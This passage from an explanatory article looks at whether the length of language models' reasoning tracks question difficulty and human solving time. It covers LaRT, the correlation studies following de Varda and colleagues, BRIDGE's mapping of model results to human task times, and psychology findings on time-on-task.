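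$$E[\theta_j \mid \tau_j] = \rho\,\tau_j$$

With $\rho = -0.8$, the value in the developers' simulations, a model one standard deviation slower than average starts with an expected ability of +0.8. Its graded answers then revise this estimate. The starting estimate matters less on tests with more questions, so response length has the most influence on short tests such as AIME, which has 30 problems.

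In an AIME 2025 example from the LaRT paper, ordinary item response theory ranked the "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B, with 15 right answers and an average of 5,168 tokens, above the "instruct" version, with 14 right answers and 5,922 tokens. LaRT reversed the order. Longer responses don't always raise a model's rank, however. Qwen3-32B also had 14 right answers and averaged 8,333 tokens, but it stayed below both.

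Using response length improved predictions in tests by LaRT's developers. They combined the three competition sets into one test of 100 questions, estimated the properties of the questions from 100 models, and then predicted how 28 other models would do on questions they held back. LaRT's mean error was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for ordinary item response theory, and its error was lower in all five rounds. On MATH500, the variance of its ability estimates across different sets of 100 questions was also about 14% lower.

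How much LaRT improves prediction is hard to judge, because overconfident predictions can lower the mean absolute error. If a model's true chance of success is 70%, predicting 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives 0.30. Part of LaRT's lead could therefore come from predictions that are more extreme but not better informed.

Whether LaRT improves estimates of question difficulty depends on the number of models. With only 50, ordinary item response theory gave unusable results because almost every model failed certain questions, and the estimated difficulties of those questions became enormous. LaRT avoided this by using response length. With 75 models, ordinary item response theory was slightly more accurate than LaRT, and with 100 or more the two were similarly accurate.

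### Whether length should count toward ability

Using length is reasonable for predicting how similar models will do under the same conditions, but harder to defend for ranking models by ability. Deng and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to give 60% shorter responses on MATH500 with almost no change in accuracy. If $\varphi_i$ is 1 on every question, LaRT would treat this as an increase in speed of 0.91. With $\rho = -0.8$, LaRT's initial estimate of the model's ability would fall by 0.73, even though its accuracy had barely changed. A developer could also raise a model's ranking by training it to write more.

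Qwen3.5-9B shows the opposite risk. In a pool where longer responses usually come from more capable models, its 116,222 tokens per question would count in its favor. LaRT's developers acknowledge that some models reason at length on hard questions and still get them wrong, which conflicts with the assumption that one correlation between ability and speed holds for all models. They suggest modeling the lengths of right and wrong answers separately in future work.

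De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, explain that van der Linden's method measures a person's "effective" ability and speed. The same person would show more ability and less speed on the same test by focusing more on accuracy. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* distinguishes this effective ability from the target ability a test is meant to measure, and gives low motivation as one reason the two can differ. GPT-5.5 would have five effective abilities in OckBench, one for each effort setting, so any pooled difficulty estimate that includes its results depends on which setting the researchers chose.

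## Human solving time as an outside measure

Pooled difficulty still depends on which models and settings researchers choose, but no model's errors, wordiness or token cap can change how long people need to answer a question. If response length correlates with human solving time, chance variation in a batch of model answers can't explain the correlation.

Human solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. It includes the time to read the question, and it depends on people's skill, motivation and tiredness. Some people give up early on hard questions, which shortens the measured time. Models can also be slow on questions that people answer quickly, such as 2 plus 3, on which one model wrote 901 tokens.

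### Seconds and tokens

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared human response times with the number of reasoning tokens that models wrote on the same questions. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they counted tokens because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

The published study covers seven tasks, counting arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words separately:

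| Task | Questions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning (for example, ordering items from pairwise comparisons) | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgments about causes | 144 | 58 |
| ARC puzzles (working out a rule from pairs of colored grids) | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

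For DeepSeek-R1, the main model, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives an average correlation of 0.57 between response length and human solving time within a task, and a correlation of 0.97 across the tasks' averages. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both. The results also held for five other open reasoning models.

The 0.97 figure is less informative than it looks because it rests on seven averages, which hide the variation between questions, and because the tasks differ greatly in format. A sum takes less time to read and answer than a grid puzzle, regardless of how hard the reasoning is.

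The correlation of 0.57 is more relevant to comparing two questions. If the logarithms of length and time roughly follow bell curves, then for two random questions from the same task, the one with the longer response also takes people longer about 69% of the time. Length therefore tracks difficulty on average, but ranking questions by length would put nearly a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

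### Wrong answers and long questions

De Varda and colleagues compared accuracy separately from length and concluded that people and models also tend to solve the same problems. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzes their released data and correlates response length with human solving time, including responses that were wrong or couldn't be scored.

This makes little difference for arithmetic, where the reasoning models were nearly always right, or for relational reasoning, where each made only five to eight errors. It matters more for the ARC puzzles, where one model, gpt-oss-20b, gave a readable answer to only 119 of the 400. Wrong responses tend to be long, so if people are also slow on the puzzles that models fail, these responses could create part of the link between length and human time. Even with them included, the rank correlation between the two was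 only 0.16 to 0.30 for the five reasoning models that Wang compared. By the same calculation as before, if we took two puzzles, the one with the longer response would also be the slower one for people 55% to 60% of the time.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used a different task to check the effect of wrong answers. Each of 160 questions gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The 120 participants each answered 40 questions.

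Longer questions took people more time, with a correlation of 0.67, so Arthur removed the effect of question length from both token counts and human time. The remaining correlation between the two ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. Restricting the data to correct answers didn't change this correlation significantly, so wrong answers probably weren't causing it. The correlation also appeared in DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that Arthur prompted to think step by step. It was 0.20, not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33.

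Those figures come from one response per question. When Arthur averaged 25 responses per question, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. Averaging reduces chance variation in length, which would explain the gain, but the repeated responses also used a higher temperature. For gpt-oss-20b, the estimate settled only after 19 responses per question.

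People and models also made similar errors. People chose the listed answer 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models reason about the questions instead of recalling memorized answers. But ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, and people might also spend longer on ambiguous questions.

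Reasoning effort can track human time on tasks that are partly a matter of judgment, as well as on questions with a right answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, found that the reasoning effort of three models predicted how long people took to make content moderation decisions.

### Does the extra text have to be useful?

The study by de Varda and colleagues drew several critical replies. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that a correlation doesn't show that the tokens help the model succeed. They changed the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is a reliable finding about behavior and doesn't depend on people and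 models using the same algorithm.

The objection that extra tokens may contribute nothing to the answer matters less if the aim is only to estimate difficulty, since response length could still be a good sign of it. But if a model writes more on certain questions only because of a tendency learned in training, retraining may remove that tendency, and length would then no longer indicate difficulty.

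Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changes the agreement with human solving time. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three settings on six of the tasks, leaving out ARC. The average agreement was almost identical at all three settings. However, the setting barely changed response length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks, so the experiment couldn't show much about what happens when length changes a lot. The same weakness may affect the accuracy test by Vankov and colleagues, who used one of these models.

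A correlation also wouldn't reflect some changes in length. If a model wrote exactly twice as much on every question, its correlation with human time would stay the same. Extra text on only particular kinds of questions can lower the correlation.

The arithmetic questions are a more direct test, because researchers know what makes one sum harder than another. Hu and Wang compared sums with and without carrying, sums of two and three numbers, sums of one- and two-digit numbers, and additions with subtractions. Responses to the harder version used more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Only 16 of these comparisons were distinct, each repeated at three effort settings that hardly changed the responses, but the results agree well with the human times. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same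 difference.

Training a model to imitate another can considerably weaken the agreement between response length and human solving time. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports an average correlation with human time of 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for models trained to imitate it. A correlation measured on R1 may therefore overstate how well length indicates difficulty in smaller models of this kind, such as R1-Distill.

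### Predicting human time from success alone

Models' successes and failures can predict human solving time without any token counts. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) starts from a table of which models solved which tasks in several benchmarks, with about half of the entries filled in. It estimates every task's difficulty $b_i$ by fitting an item response theory model with a separate discrimination parameter for each task.

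They then needed a way to turn difficulty into hours and minutes. The research group METR had published human completion times for 170 tasks, ranging from single-step computer operations to AI research projects. The times are for people who know the field but haven't seen the particular task. On these tasks, the logarithm of human time rose roughly in a straight line with difficulty, which gives

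$$h_i \approx h_0 \times 2.26^{\,b_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the human time for task $i$ and $h_0$ is the time at difficulty 0. A task three units more difficult than another should therefore take people about 11.5 times as long. The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time ($R^2 = 0.81$).

That corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.57 for response length within a task. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks vary far more in human solving time than the questions within one of the MIT study's tasks, and a wider range usually produces a higher correlation.

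Liu and colleagues next predicted human times for benchmarks they hadn't used to fit the line. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real software problems, which people had sorted into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The predictions matched these ranges better than estimates based on simple success rates, and better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Success rates do poorly partly because they don't account for the ability of the models that attempted each task.

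On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the fastest human team's time, but $R^2$ was only 0.45. This can happen if the human times didn't vary much. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, predicting the same typical time for every challenge would have fallen in that range for about 80% of them. The test also left out challenges that no model had solved.

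BRIDGE avoids the problem of wordy models, but it needs results from many models and doesn't show why a task is difficult. It predicts the same human time for any two tasks with the same difficulty. If models fail more often on the insight question described earlier than on the routine one, BRIDGE will usually predict a longer human time for the insight question, even if people spend longer on the routine one.

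### When taking longer helps people

Psychologists have long known that human solving time is an ambiguous measure of difficulty. A person may answer slowly because they are careful or because they lack practice.

In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) studied 1,020 adults in Germany who took computer-based tests without a time limit. In one reading task, people had to search a list of rules for the latest time children should arrive at preschool. In one problem-solving task, they had to search several job websites and bookmark those that required neither registration nor a fee.

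| | Reading | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 49 | 18 |
| Chance of success, average person and task | 65% | 33% |
| Effect of time on success | −0.61 | +0.56 |
| Correlation of that effect with how easy the task is | −0.39 | −0.61 |

The effect of time is how much the log odds of success change as log time increases, after adjusting for each person's skill and each task's difficulty. People who took longer on a task were less likely to get it right in reading but more likely to in problem solving.

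Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of a task people can do automatically. Practiced readers recognize words and connect sentences with little effort, so a quick answer is a sign of fluency. Problem solving takes deliberate steps, and people who hurry may skip some. But taking longer may not have caused the successes, because the participants chose their own pace.

The sign of the effect of time can change even within reading. The effect was −1.90 for a skilled reader on an easy task and +0.55 for a poor reader on a difficult one. The pattern was similar in problem solving, where time helped most on difficult tasks and for less skilled people. Neubauer had already found in 1990 that slower people did worse on easy puzzles made of figures and better on hard ones, with no correlation for puzzles of medium difficulty.

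These comparisons show that the average time people take on a task reflects both careful work and lack of fluency, in proportions that vary from task to task. Because they compare people working on the same task, they don't show that average human time is a poor guide to which of two tasks is harder.

On the ARC puzzles, Wang found that people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. The gap was about 38% on the hardest puzzles and 14% on the easiest quarter. The reasoning models showed the opposite pattern, with failed responses longer than successful ones. The contrast between people and models was similar on the intuitive questions, though the difference for people was not statistically significant. On relational reasoning, whether the models' failed or successful responses were longer depended on how Wang set up the analysis, and the models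 made few errors.

The model results are weaker evidence than the repeated-answer experiments, because each model answered each puzzle only once. The right and wrong responses to a puzzle therefore come from different models, which may differ in how much they usually write. The human attempts also come from different people, and more motivated people may persist longer and succeed more often.

People who fail a puzzle quickly often seem to have given up. Among failed attempts at ARC puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Quick failures lower the average time on puzzles that many people abandon, much as models that stop early lower the average response length on very large puzzles. Researchers can exclude failed attempts, but that would leave few people on the hardest puzzles, and they would tend to be the most able.
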